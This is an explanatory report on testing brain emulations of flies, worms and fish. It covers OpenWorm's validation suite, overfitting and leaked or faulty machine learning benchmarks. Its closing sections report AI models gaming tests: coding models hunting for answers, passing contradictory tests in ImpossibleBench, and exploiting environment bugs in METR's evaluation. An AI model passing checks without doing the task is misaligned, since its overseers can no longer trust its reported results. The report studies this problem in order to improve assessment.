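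The grooming circuit gave a similar result. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, though one might expect both to do so from the wiring diagram. Recordings from live flies matched this prediction. The free parameter had been fitted to the feeding circuit, which doesn't overlap with this one, so tuning can't easily explain the success.

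The model's errors also show which parts of the fly it is missing. It wrongly predicted that activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would have no effect on feeding, because the model's neurons start out silent and Phantom has nothing to suppress. It also misjudged a neuron called Usnea, and a further experiment suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. A decoder trained on real gaits would tend to hide such gaps, because training rewards it for producing the right movement whatever the brain sends it.

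There are two reasons to be cautious about the score. Some of the 164 comparisons were with results that the team had already published, so they weren't strictly predictions. Modellers also make choices that nobody counts as free parameters. For example, the model treats the chemical glutamate as inhibitory, which earlier experiments support. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, the share of false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent, and bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model. A builder under pressure to pass could try both settings, keep the better one, and still claim to have fitted only one number.

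### Fly brains at the games console

In September 2026, anyone with a coding assistant could try to build something like the Eon fly. Janelia, Google and the University of Cambridge had just published a connectome of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons. Unlike the map that Eon used, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so modellers can follow motor signals further toward the muscles. Within days, programmers had connected the new connectome to video games.

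Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, had a simulated fly brain play the shooting game Doom. His program turns each frame into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons and turns the resulting activity into moves and shots. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains that when the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons are stimulated, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the player still wasn't surviving after thousands of rounds. Wormuth has said that there is no evidence of learning and that an earlier version failed basic tests of conditioning.

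A fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, in which players slash at approaching blocks in time to music, did much better. But *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that its creator said it was overtrained on one track and didn't generalise to others. It made little use of what it saw. Mineault looked at the code of other demonstrations where he could find it and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some train a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, and for these, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point".

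These were stunts, and most of their makers said so. But the Beat Saber fly is a clear case of overfitting in a model built on a real connectome, and testing it on a different song was enough to reveal this. A video of it playing the original song could not have revealed the overfitting, because a fly that responds to the blocks and a fly that has memorised the song would make the same moves.

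## Are existing animal tests already used as tuning targets?

At least one project plans to use existing animal tests as tuning targets. OpenWorm, an international open-source effort to build a virtual *C. elegans*, has written a validation suite for a whole animal, which few projects have done. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), a design document from February, sets pass marks for single neurons, neural activity, movement and responses to damage. It also proposes tuning the model on some of the same measures. This could lead to overfitting, but much of the suite was not yet running by June 2026, so overfitting has not been shown.

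### Four tiers of test

The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers write small automatic tests and run them whenever somebody changes the code. Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook described an earlier version at OpenWorm in 2018, with "unit tests" based on worm data that ran continuously while developers refined the models. Under the new plan, every proposed change to the model would go through these tiers:

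| Tier | What the model must match | Pass mark | Can a failure block the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single cells | Electrical and calcium recordings from individual neurons | Within about 20 percent, with separate limits for some properties | No |
| 2. Network | A published dataset on how the worm's neurons act together | Correlation above 0.5 | Yes |
| 3. Movement | Speed; wavelength, frequency and amplitude of the body's bends; crawling or swimming | Within 15 percent of the published mean | Yes |
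| 4. Perturbations | Effects of mutations and of killing, silencing or activating neurons | Right direction for at least 70 percent | Not at first |

Some of these tests cover less than they appear to in the table. Good single-cell recordings exist for only about seven kinds of neuron, so for the other 121 or so, OpenWorm would check whether the model's electrical currents fit the genes that the neuron expresses. The fifth movement measure is a category, such as "crawling", so it isn't clear how it could be within 15 percent of the mean.

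Programmers are supposed to change a program until it passes its tests, because the tests define what the program must do. Tests of a worm model only sample what worms do, so changing the model until it passes can lead to overfitting.

### Calibration and validation

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches some data. Validation means checking the calibrated model against data that wasn't used to choose those parameters. Both compare the model with the animal, so they are easy to confuse, but a match produced by calibration can't also serve as validation.

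OpenWorm uses the same movement measures to tune its model and to test it. Contributors have to follow an eight-step routine whose later steps are to build the model, tune it, render the result and compare it with the reference. For movement, the tuning step adjusts the simulated body's physical parameters by gradient descent, "using kinematic metrics as loss". The loss is the number that gradient descent reduces, and the kinematic metrics include speed and wavelength. Two steps later, the contributor compares the same metrics with the same data and reports a pass or a fail. OpenWorm would also like to add a mode that suggests, alongside each result, how to change every parameter to improve it.

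OpenWorm's *DD017* (2026), a proposal dated two days after the suite, goes further and would define the loss as the sum of all the suite's criteria. Its example loss adds up the errors in speed, wavelength, time between defecations and match with the neural data. One of the proposal's criteria for success is that automatically fitted parameters beat hand-tuned ones on the suite, which they probably would because the optimiser would be fitting them to the suite.

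The builder can see all the reference data, because the plan puts it inside the software, in a folder that any contributor can open. The suite's design doesn't describe holding out any of the data for testing. Some zebrafish and mouse benchmarks do withhold recordings from their entrants. OpenWorm's developers know the practice too, since they propose to check a fast approximation of the body's physics against held-out simulations.

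### The case for tuning on the measures

The developers have a good reason for this, because a model has to be calibrated on something. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026) describes a neural model in which all 302 neurons currently share the same four ion channels, with properties that the developers took from a model of worm muscle, and every chemical synapse has the same strength. These values can't be right for every neuron, and for most neurons nobody has measured the right ones.

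Without an optimiser, developers can still tune a model to a target by guessing values and rerunning it, which is harder to document than automated tuning. OpenWorm describes a developer who wants the simulated worm to defecate every 50 seconds. The first run gives 38 seconds, so the developer changes one number and gets 62, then keeps adjusting, perhaps 20 to 50 times, with each run taking hours.

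The developers' best argument is that fitted parameters keep their physical meaning. If the optimiser gives a neuron a certain potassium conductance, someone could in principle measure that neuron and check whether the value is right.

Such a measurement would be a real validation, but until somebody makes it, the data constrain the fitted values only weakly. There are 512 of these values, four channel strengths for each of 128 kinds of neuron, and the movement tier supplies only four numbers to fit them to. The neural data add many more constraints, but only for part of the worm.

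If the model passed the tests after such tuning, that would show that it can reproduce all the measures at once with its wiring fixed, which is not trivial. It would also suggest that nothing is grossly wrong, and repeating the tests would reveal when a later change broke something. But a pass would give little evidence about how the model behaves in conditions that the tuning left out. It would also give little evidence that the match comes from the simulated nervous system, since the tuned parameters include the stiffness of the body's springs and the viscosity of its fluid.

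### What the safeguards prevent

OpenWorm guards well against some other forms of self-deception. Contributors must write down what they expect before they run anything. They must also set pass marks from the reference data before they see the model's output, which resembles pre-registration. The project calls moving a threshold to help a poorly performing model "data-fitting, not validation". Contributors must choose values with a systematic optimiser, not by trying a few by hand and keeping the closest. They must save the optimiser's history, so an assessor could see how much tuning went into a pass.

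Under these rules, builders can't change the target, but they can still tune their models to it. The written prediction also gives limited protection, because contributors replace it with measured values before they build the model. In OpenWorm's worked example, a developer predicted an oscillation period of 0.36 milliseconds, measured 0.725 milliseconds in an older version of the simulator, and tuned the new version to match the measured value.

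Testing at several levels does more to limit overfitting, since settings that compensate for each other at one level may fail at another. So does OpenWorm's rule that contributors may change the strength of a synapse but may not add one just to fix a correlation.

The suite includes perturbation tests because a model can produce normal behaviour for the wrong reasons. For example, if a developer removes the touch neurons, the simulated worm should stop responding to gentle touch. The example loss in the tuning proposal leaves these tests out, so they could be the closest the suite has to an independent check. But they are only advisory at first, so a model could fail all of them and still enter the main version.

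The pass mark for OpenWorm's tests may also be too low. OpenWorm lists six standard perturbations, and the expected effect of five of them is worse movement of some kind. A model that always predicted worse movement would therefore get the direction right in 83 percent of cases and pass. Similarly, always predicting "no" scored 87 percent on the fly's feeding test. Two of the six expected effects also come from simulations with BAAIWorm, the 2024 worm model, not from animal experiments.

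### Does a 15 percent band make sense?

OpenWorm bases its movement band on a database of thousands of tracked worms that Yemini and colleagues published in 2013. It says that speed, bend amplitude and wavelength typically have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 15 to 25 percent among ordinary laboratory worms. It reasons that a model within 15 percent of the mean would be inside the natural variation, and that a closer match would be "overfitting to a specific animal".

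But the test compares the model with an average, not with a specific animal, and a large sample gives a precise estimate of an average. If crawling speed has a standard deviation of 20 percent in a sample of 1,000 worms, the standard error of the mean is 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 percent. A model that crawls 14 percent too slowly would still pass, even though it would be more than 20 standard errors from the mean.

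The 15 percent band is too narrow, however, to test whether something moves like an individual worm. If each measure follows a bell curve, 45 to 68 percent of real worms would fall within 15 percent of the mean on any one measure. If the three measures were independent, only 9 to 32 percent would on all three. They aren't independent, so the true share is probably higher, but many healthy worms would still fail.

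A better test would simulate many worms and compare their average and spread with those of real worms. A 15 percent tolerance might still be reasonable for a rough model, but it would have to be justified by how much error matters for the model's purpose. OpenWorm's *DD024* (2026), a data inventory dated a week after the suite, still listed the statistics meant to support the 15 percent band as data to be downloaded.

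The published means also differ between sources. OpenWorm's *How We Know It's Working*, a guide for general readers, gives a crawling speed of about 0.2 millimetres per second, a frequency of about 0.5 waves per second and a wavelength of about 1.5 millimetres. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD001*, give the crawling wavelength as 0.65 millimetres, so the guide's wavelength is probably a mistake.

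They also report results from 2018 in which the simulated body crawled at 0.13 to 0.15 millimetres per second, with 0.36 to 0.37 waves per second. Both results fall inside their listed experimental ranges of 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres per second and 0.3 to 0.8 waves per second. Against the guide's figures, both would be at least 25 percent too low and fail. A builder who could choose the reference after seeing the results could pick the one that the emulation passes.

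### A mismatch in the neural data

For the network test, the model would run for 60 seconds without any stimulus. Software would calculate how closely the calcium signals of each pair of neurons rise and fall together, producing a 302-by-302 grid of correlations. It would then correlate this grid with one from real worms. The pass mark is a correlation of 0.5, at which one grid accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

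OpenWorm describes the real grid as correlations among all 302 neurons during spontaneous activity. But in the paper it cites, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated one neuron at a time in 113 immobilised worms and mapped the responses. They covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the possible pairs in the whole nervous system. They recorded spontaneous activity separately, but OpenWorm's command for loading the grid fetches the map of responses to stimulation.

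This matters because one neuron may drive another without being driven by it, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions. A faithful model could therefore score badly, and an optimiser that used the score as its loss might push the parameters away from the right values. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* made a fairer comparison by stimulating the simulated neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with the measured map.

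OpenWorm's reason for choosing 0.5 is also hard to confirm. It says that separate recording sessions agree only at 0.6 to 0.8, so a model at 0.5 would be approaching the best possible score. It credits that range to Randi and colleagues, but the main text of their paper doesn't give it.

Their results do offer some reassurance about tuning. They took a model based on the worm's wiring and fitted the strength and sign of its connections to the measured responses, without adding any new connections. The fitted model matched the responses better but still poorly, seemingly in part because worm neurons also signal with neuropeptides, which travel outside the wired connections. A builder who has to keep the real wiring may therefore be unable to tune away every error, at least on a test as detailed as this one.

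OpenWorm plans a further test of this kind of signalling. Randi and colleagues also measured mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, and the model would have to reproduce the difference between mutant and normal worms with a correlation above 0.3. Once the model includes neuropeptides, OpenWorm would block changes that fail this test.

### What was running by June 2026

OpenWorm says the movement test could not run because its analysis software, dormant since January 2020, no longer worked with a current version of Python. Scripts for the single-cell tests existed, but nobody had automated them. Elsewhere, however, OpenWorm describes its current model as validated to within 15 percent on speed, wavelength and frequency, citing papers from 2018.

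Most of the tuning was also still only planned, so the project could still set some data aside. Setting aside half of the normal worms would do little, because both halves would have almost the same average speed. The data set aside would have to come from different conditions. For instance, developers could tune on crawling and test on swimming, or tune on normal worms and test on mutants. But many of those results are already public, so the project would have to trust its contributors not to tune on them.

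## What happened to machine learning benchmarks once builders knew them?

Machine learning researchers have for decades tuned models against public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Their experience is probably the best guide to what builders would do with a known set of animal tests. After almost ten years, two heavily used image benchmarks still ranked models well, but OpenAI stopped using two popular coding benchmarks within two years of adopting them.

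Benchmarks become unreliable for different reasons. Builders may try many models and keep whichever scores best (repeated selection). The answers may leak into the models' training data. Or the tests may be faulty, rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. A benchmark can withstand one of these problems and still fail because of another.

### Two image benchmarks after a decade

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. For years, researchers trained models on one part of each collection and compared them on another part, which stayed the same. By the late 2010s, researchers worried that the top-scoring models were good at classifying those particular photographs and few others.

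Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the sources of the photographs and the instructions for labellers. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Some of their results:

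| Model | Original test | New test | Rank on original, then new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet, top model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. This looks like severe overfitting, and on ImageNet the loss was worth about five years of progress. But if the later models had owed their high scores to tuning, they should have lost the most on new photographs, and in fact they tended to lose the least. On ImageNet, the scores roughly followed the line

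new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so each point that researchers had gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models probably scored lower on the new photographs because those were slightly harder. On ImageNet, the models scored 12 points lower on the new photographs than on the original test, but 2 points higher when the new set included only the photographs that labellers agreed on most. The researchers did not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

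*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a subtle statistical bias, so overfitting could explain less of it. Recht's team had asked about ten people per photograph whether it showed the object named on its label, then picked new photographs with the same approval rates as the old ones. An approval rate based on ten people is noisy. The new photographs also came from an unsorted pool with many poor ones in it, so a high rate was more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an ImageNet photograph with the same rate.

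In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model of this bias, a fraction k/(n + k) of the new test set resembles the unsorted pool instead of ImageNet, where n is the number of people who rate each photograph and k is a constant that is larger when the photographs in the pool are more alike. If k is 4, ten raters leave 29 percent of the set resembling the pool, and forty raters leave 9 percent. When they had forty people rate each photograph, average approval was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

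An assessor could make the same mistake when retesting a mouse emulation against new mice matched to the old ones on a single maze run. If the new colony is slower on average, many of the matched mice will be slow mice that happened to run fast that time. The emulation may then look overfitted even if it isn't.

The stable ranking is also less reassuring for an assessor than for a researcher. A researcher mostly wants to know which model is better, but an assessor has to decide whether an emulation reaches a pass mark. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the best ImageNet models would have passed the original test comfortably, and every model would have failed the new one. An assessor who writes a new test therefore has to set a new pass mark, ideally by measuring how much real animals differ from each other on that test.

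### Why repeated selection did so little harm

If a model scores lower on a retest with new photographs, it may have overfitted to the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, mostly avoids this problem by splitting each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission. They see their score on the private part, which decides the winner, only when the competition ends. A model that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

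*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. The scores matched closely even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the gaps were typically below one point. They were often larger than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to change who did well. Five of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy had bigger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the other four had test sets that were very small, at least in effect.

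Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing test sets so much did so little damage. One is that models resemble each other. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), image classifiers are so similar that a test set stays reliable through more reuse than expected. If two models give the same answers on 85 percent of the images, only the other 15 percent can make their scores differ, so a thousand such models provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score.

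Builders also had limited freedom to fit their models to the test, because they trained on a separate set of images and used the test mainly to choose between finished models. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training may produce too narrow a range of models for anyone to find one that does well on the test and little else. They also suggest that researchers in effect follow the Ladder, a method for running competitions that restricts how contestants interact with the test set. They had little evidence to favour either explanation. The number of possible answers may matter too, because in theory a test with many categories, such as ImageNet with 1,000, is harder to overfit through reuse than one with two.

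Kaggle contestants also had a good reason to avoid overfitting, because their scores on hidden data decided the prize, while a builder who can qualify by passing a known test has no such reason.

Newer evidence is a bit less comforting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings. Overtuning happens when a search picks settings that look better on the validation data but do worse on new data. About 40 percent of the searches showed at least some overtuning. Several methods based on decision trees were robust to it, while the two neural network designs were among the more prone.

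### Picking the best of 27

Repeated selection does more harm when competitors' scores are noisy and close together. Both were true of Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard where Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues measured the noise by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models scored between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A builder who published only the better score would have climbed several places, in the first case without improving the model.

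A margin of 20 points either way corresponds to a standard error of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical models and their scores were that noisy, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine, but nobody could tell how much from the published score.

Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The paper's simulations are also hard to use because the reported gains seem inconsistent, at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The experiment with identical models doesn't depend on these simulations, but it tested only one pair.

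### When the answers leak

The image models in the 2019 retests were trained on fixed sets of photographs, so the test answers could not easily get into their training data. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions with their solutions.

One such benchmark is GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, written by people and designed to match GSM8k in difficulty. People who tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20. Other people, working under a time limit, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.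 Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models were less accurate on new arithmetic problems than on the known benchmark, by up to 8 percent. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

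Memorisation explains only part of the drop in scores. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having been trained on the test, while the Llemma models had been trained on a few of its problems and barely overfitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some builders gathered training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score, neither of which requires training on test questions.

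In the Chatbot Arena study, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. As the share increased from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with the same style of question, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Performance on other tasks improved much less. Keeping the exact questions secret would not have prevented the gain on ArenaHard, because the model had learned what kind of question to expect.

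Benchmark tasks have also leaked into the training data of leading models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real bug or request in a public software project. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI had another model prompt each of them for up to 15 turns, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much that raised their scores.

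### When the tests are wrong

The same audit found that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

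That percentage applies only to tasks that a model kept failing, so it overstates the problem for the benchmark as a whole. It still comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. If no honest solver could pass those, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best model at the time had already scored 80.9 percent. The audit covered only failures, so it would also have missed most tests that were too easy to pass.

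Faulty tests and leaked answers make each other worse, because exposure to the answer can matter more than skill when a task description omits something the solver needs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added this setting in a later version. A solver who had only the task description would probably have failed.

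OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. By July 2026 it had withdrawn that advice. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI's review process classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken overall. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

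Scores on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed about a third of the broken ones even if it solved every sound one. Lax tests could explain many of those passes, and lucky guesses or leaked answers some of the rest. The rise surely includes real progress, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

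### What carries over to animal emulations

Repeated selection would probably do more harm to an animal suite than it did to ImageNet, because the suite would have fewer independent examples. One of the Kaggle competitions with a large gap had a test set of about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so they count for less than the same number from different people. A standard formula for the effective number is

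N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where N is the number of recordings, m is the number per person and r is the correlation between recordings from the same person. If r were only 0.1, those 4,000 recordings would be worth about 69 independent ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Suppose a builder makes 20 equally good models that each get 75 percent of answers right, with independent errors. The luckiest model will, on average, score about 0.8 points too high on a test of 10,000 independent examples and about 10 points too high on a test of 69. A cautious leaderboard may not help much. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that even the Ladder, a leaderboard of this kind, allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. Tests of brain emulations can also have small samples of animals. ZAPBench's zebrafish recordings, for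 example, all come from one fish.

The builders behind the mild results on ImageNet and Kaggle also mostly used the test to compare finished models. OpenWorm plans to use gradient descent to fit its worm to the same movement measures that it will later test. This is closer to training on the test photographs, so the ImageNet and Kaggle results give little reason to expect a similarly mild result for OpenWorm.

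Leaks are also harder to prevent with emulations. A company that trains language models can try to filter benchmark answers out of its data, but an emulation's builder often needs the published recordings because the connectome doesn't determine most of the parameters. Those same recordings may be the only ones an assessor has.

Animal tests can be faulty in the same way as coding tests. OpenWorm's planned network test uses mismatched data, so it could fail a faithful worm emulation and pass a wrongly tuned one. Noisy recordings would have a similar effect if the builder fitted the emulation to the noise.

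Some differences between brain emulation and machine learning make overfitting less likely. A builder who has to keep the real wiring has less freedom than one who can train any network. When Randi and colleagues fitted a model with the worm's wiring to their measurements, the model still matched those measurements poorly. A test that compares thousands of neurons at once is harder to pass by luck than one with a yes-or-no answer. Large emulations are expensive to run, which limits how many variants a builder can try. An assessor can also record new animals, whose data cannot have leaked. This is fairly easy with worms and flies and much harder with mice.

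But testing on new animals doing the same thing would only repeat the ImageNet retest, which drew new examples from nearly the same source. An emulation has to be right in conditions quite unlike its tests. The worm brain that Brunton and colleagues taught to walk in a fly's body would probably match new recordings of walking flies about as well as the old ones, because flies walk in much the same way. Such a retest would show no overfitting to particular flies, even though the model has the wrong brain. An assessor would be more likely to detect the wrong brain with a perturbation test, or by testing a behaviour other than walking.

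## Would AI builders overfit more than human teams?

An AI builder would probably overfit more than a human team working under the same rules. It can try far more variants, and its training may have rewarded it for passing tests by any available means. But an assessor can also impose rules on an AI builder that no human team could follow, such as a requirement to forget everything and start again. Nobody has directly compared AI builders with human teams. In the closest experiment, an AI system modeled the brain of a simulated fish.

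### An AI system and a simulated fish

The zebrafish model that Liu and colleagues put into a robot, simZFish, is a program, so researchers know every connection in it. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used it in place of a living animal so that they could check a model's wiring as well as its output. They recorded the activity of 36 neural units while the simulated fish watched moving patterns. A language model then wrote hundreds of programs to predict that activity, and a search procedure used their prediction errors to choose which ones to develop further.

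The search used only three of the four combinations of motion that the fish saw. The best program's error on new recordings of those three was almost ten times lower than that of established forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. Its wiring was also wrong. One layer of visual neurons in simZFish takes its input from an earlier layer, but in the program the neurons in that later layer depended mostly on each other.

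The team then ran a second search using information about the circuit's broad layout and which connections exist, but not how strong they are. The best program from this search did much better on the unseen motion, and its wiring error was more than 30 times smaller. It also beat the human-designed forecasting methods.

The same AI system overfitted badly when it could write any program, and much less when the program had to follow the wiring. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would have overfitted more or less, because no human team attempted the task with the same information. simZFish is also far simpler than a real fish, and the researchers could observe every unit in the circuit they were modelling.

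### More attempts and more knowledge

A developer who tunes OpenWorm's model by hand might make 20 to 50 attempts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the search method that Lueckmann's team used. The method's scores typically level off after 300 to 1,000 programs, and it explores a set of ideas in hours or days instead of weeks or months. One of its tasks was ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark.

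The more variants a builder tries, the more likely it is that an unfaithful one will pass by luck. If each unfaithful variant independently has a 1 percent chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass 18 percent of the time, and at least one of 300 will pass 95 percent of the time. These figures are lower if the variants descend from one another. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) raises the same concern about AI systems that carry out whole research projects, since they can quickly produce many candidate results and report the most favourable.

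A long search can still find real improvements if the final comparison uses different data. Aygün's team also had their system write software that removes differences between laboratories from measurements of gene activity. The system searched on one dataset, and the team compared the winning programs on others, where 40 of 87 programs beat every published method on a public leaderboard.

An AI builder has probably also trained on more of the published literature about an animal than any person could read. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) gave models and 171 neuroscience experts two versions of a recent abstract, one of them altered to report a different result. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, picked the true version 81.4 percent of the time, and the experts 63.4 percent. Experts who rated their knowledge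 of the topic most highly reached only 66.2 percent. The study found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

An AI builder might therefore guess the result of an animal experiment whose data it has never seen. Choosing between two abstracts is much easier than predicting a number accurately enough to pass a test, so the study doesn't show that an AI builder could pass a secret test. This knowledge isn't bad in itself, since a builder who knows that glutamate usually inhibits neurons in the fly's brain will make a better emulation of it. The knowledge does harm when the builder uses it to adjust the emulation's output to an expected result without modelling what causes that result.

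### Why people leak test data into their models

Human teams often overfit without meaning to. One way this happens is data leakage, where information a model shouldn't have, usually about the test data, gets into the building process and makes the model look better than it is. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. It includes one review that found leakage in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers and another that found it in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers.

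These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the list collects reviews that found errors. But the true total is probably much higher. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the same researchers call about 650 papers a "vast underestimate", because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't blame careless individuals. Narayanan says he has made errors of this general kind several times and expects to make more. Their reasons for caution include pressure to publish, a bias toward publishing positive results, and hype about commercial AI. A company that makes emulations would also have investors and publicity to think about. Eon Systems, for instance, claimed much more when it announced its fly than in its technical post.

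An AI builder has no career to advance, but the company that runs it has the usual reasons to want its emulation to pass the tests. The AI's training may add to this pressure, because developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing a set of tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that this teaches models to look for the answer when they can't work it out. Gui gave leading models new problems in an environment where the answer was not available. Nearly all tried to find it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems.

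### Passing tests without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests that no honest solution can pass. It takes existing programming tasks, changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, and tells models to follow the instructions. Any pass therefore means that the model took a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of realistic tasks and 54 percent of another, but only 2.9 percent of a set of simpler ones.

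Pass rates depended heavily on how the tasks were set up. On another set of simple tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the realistic tasks, letting it stop and report a faulty test cut its rate from 54 percent to 9 percent, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

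Newer models still do this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out, and detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

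| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. An assessor could face the same problem if an AI-built emulation passed some tests properly and others through a flaw in the scoring software, because the pass rate would depend on which passes the assessor accepted.

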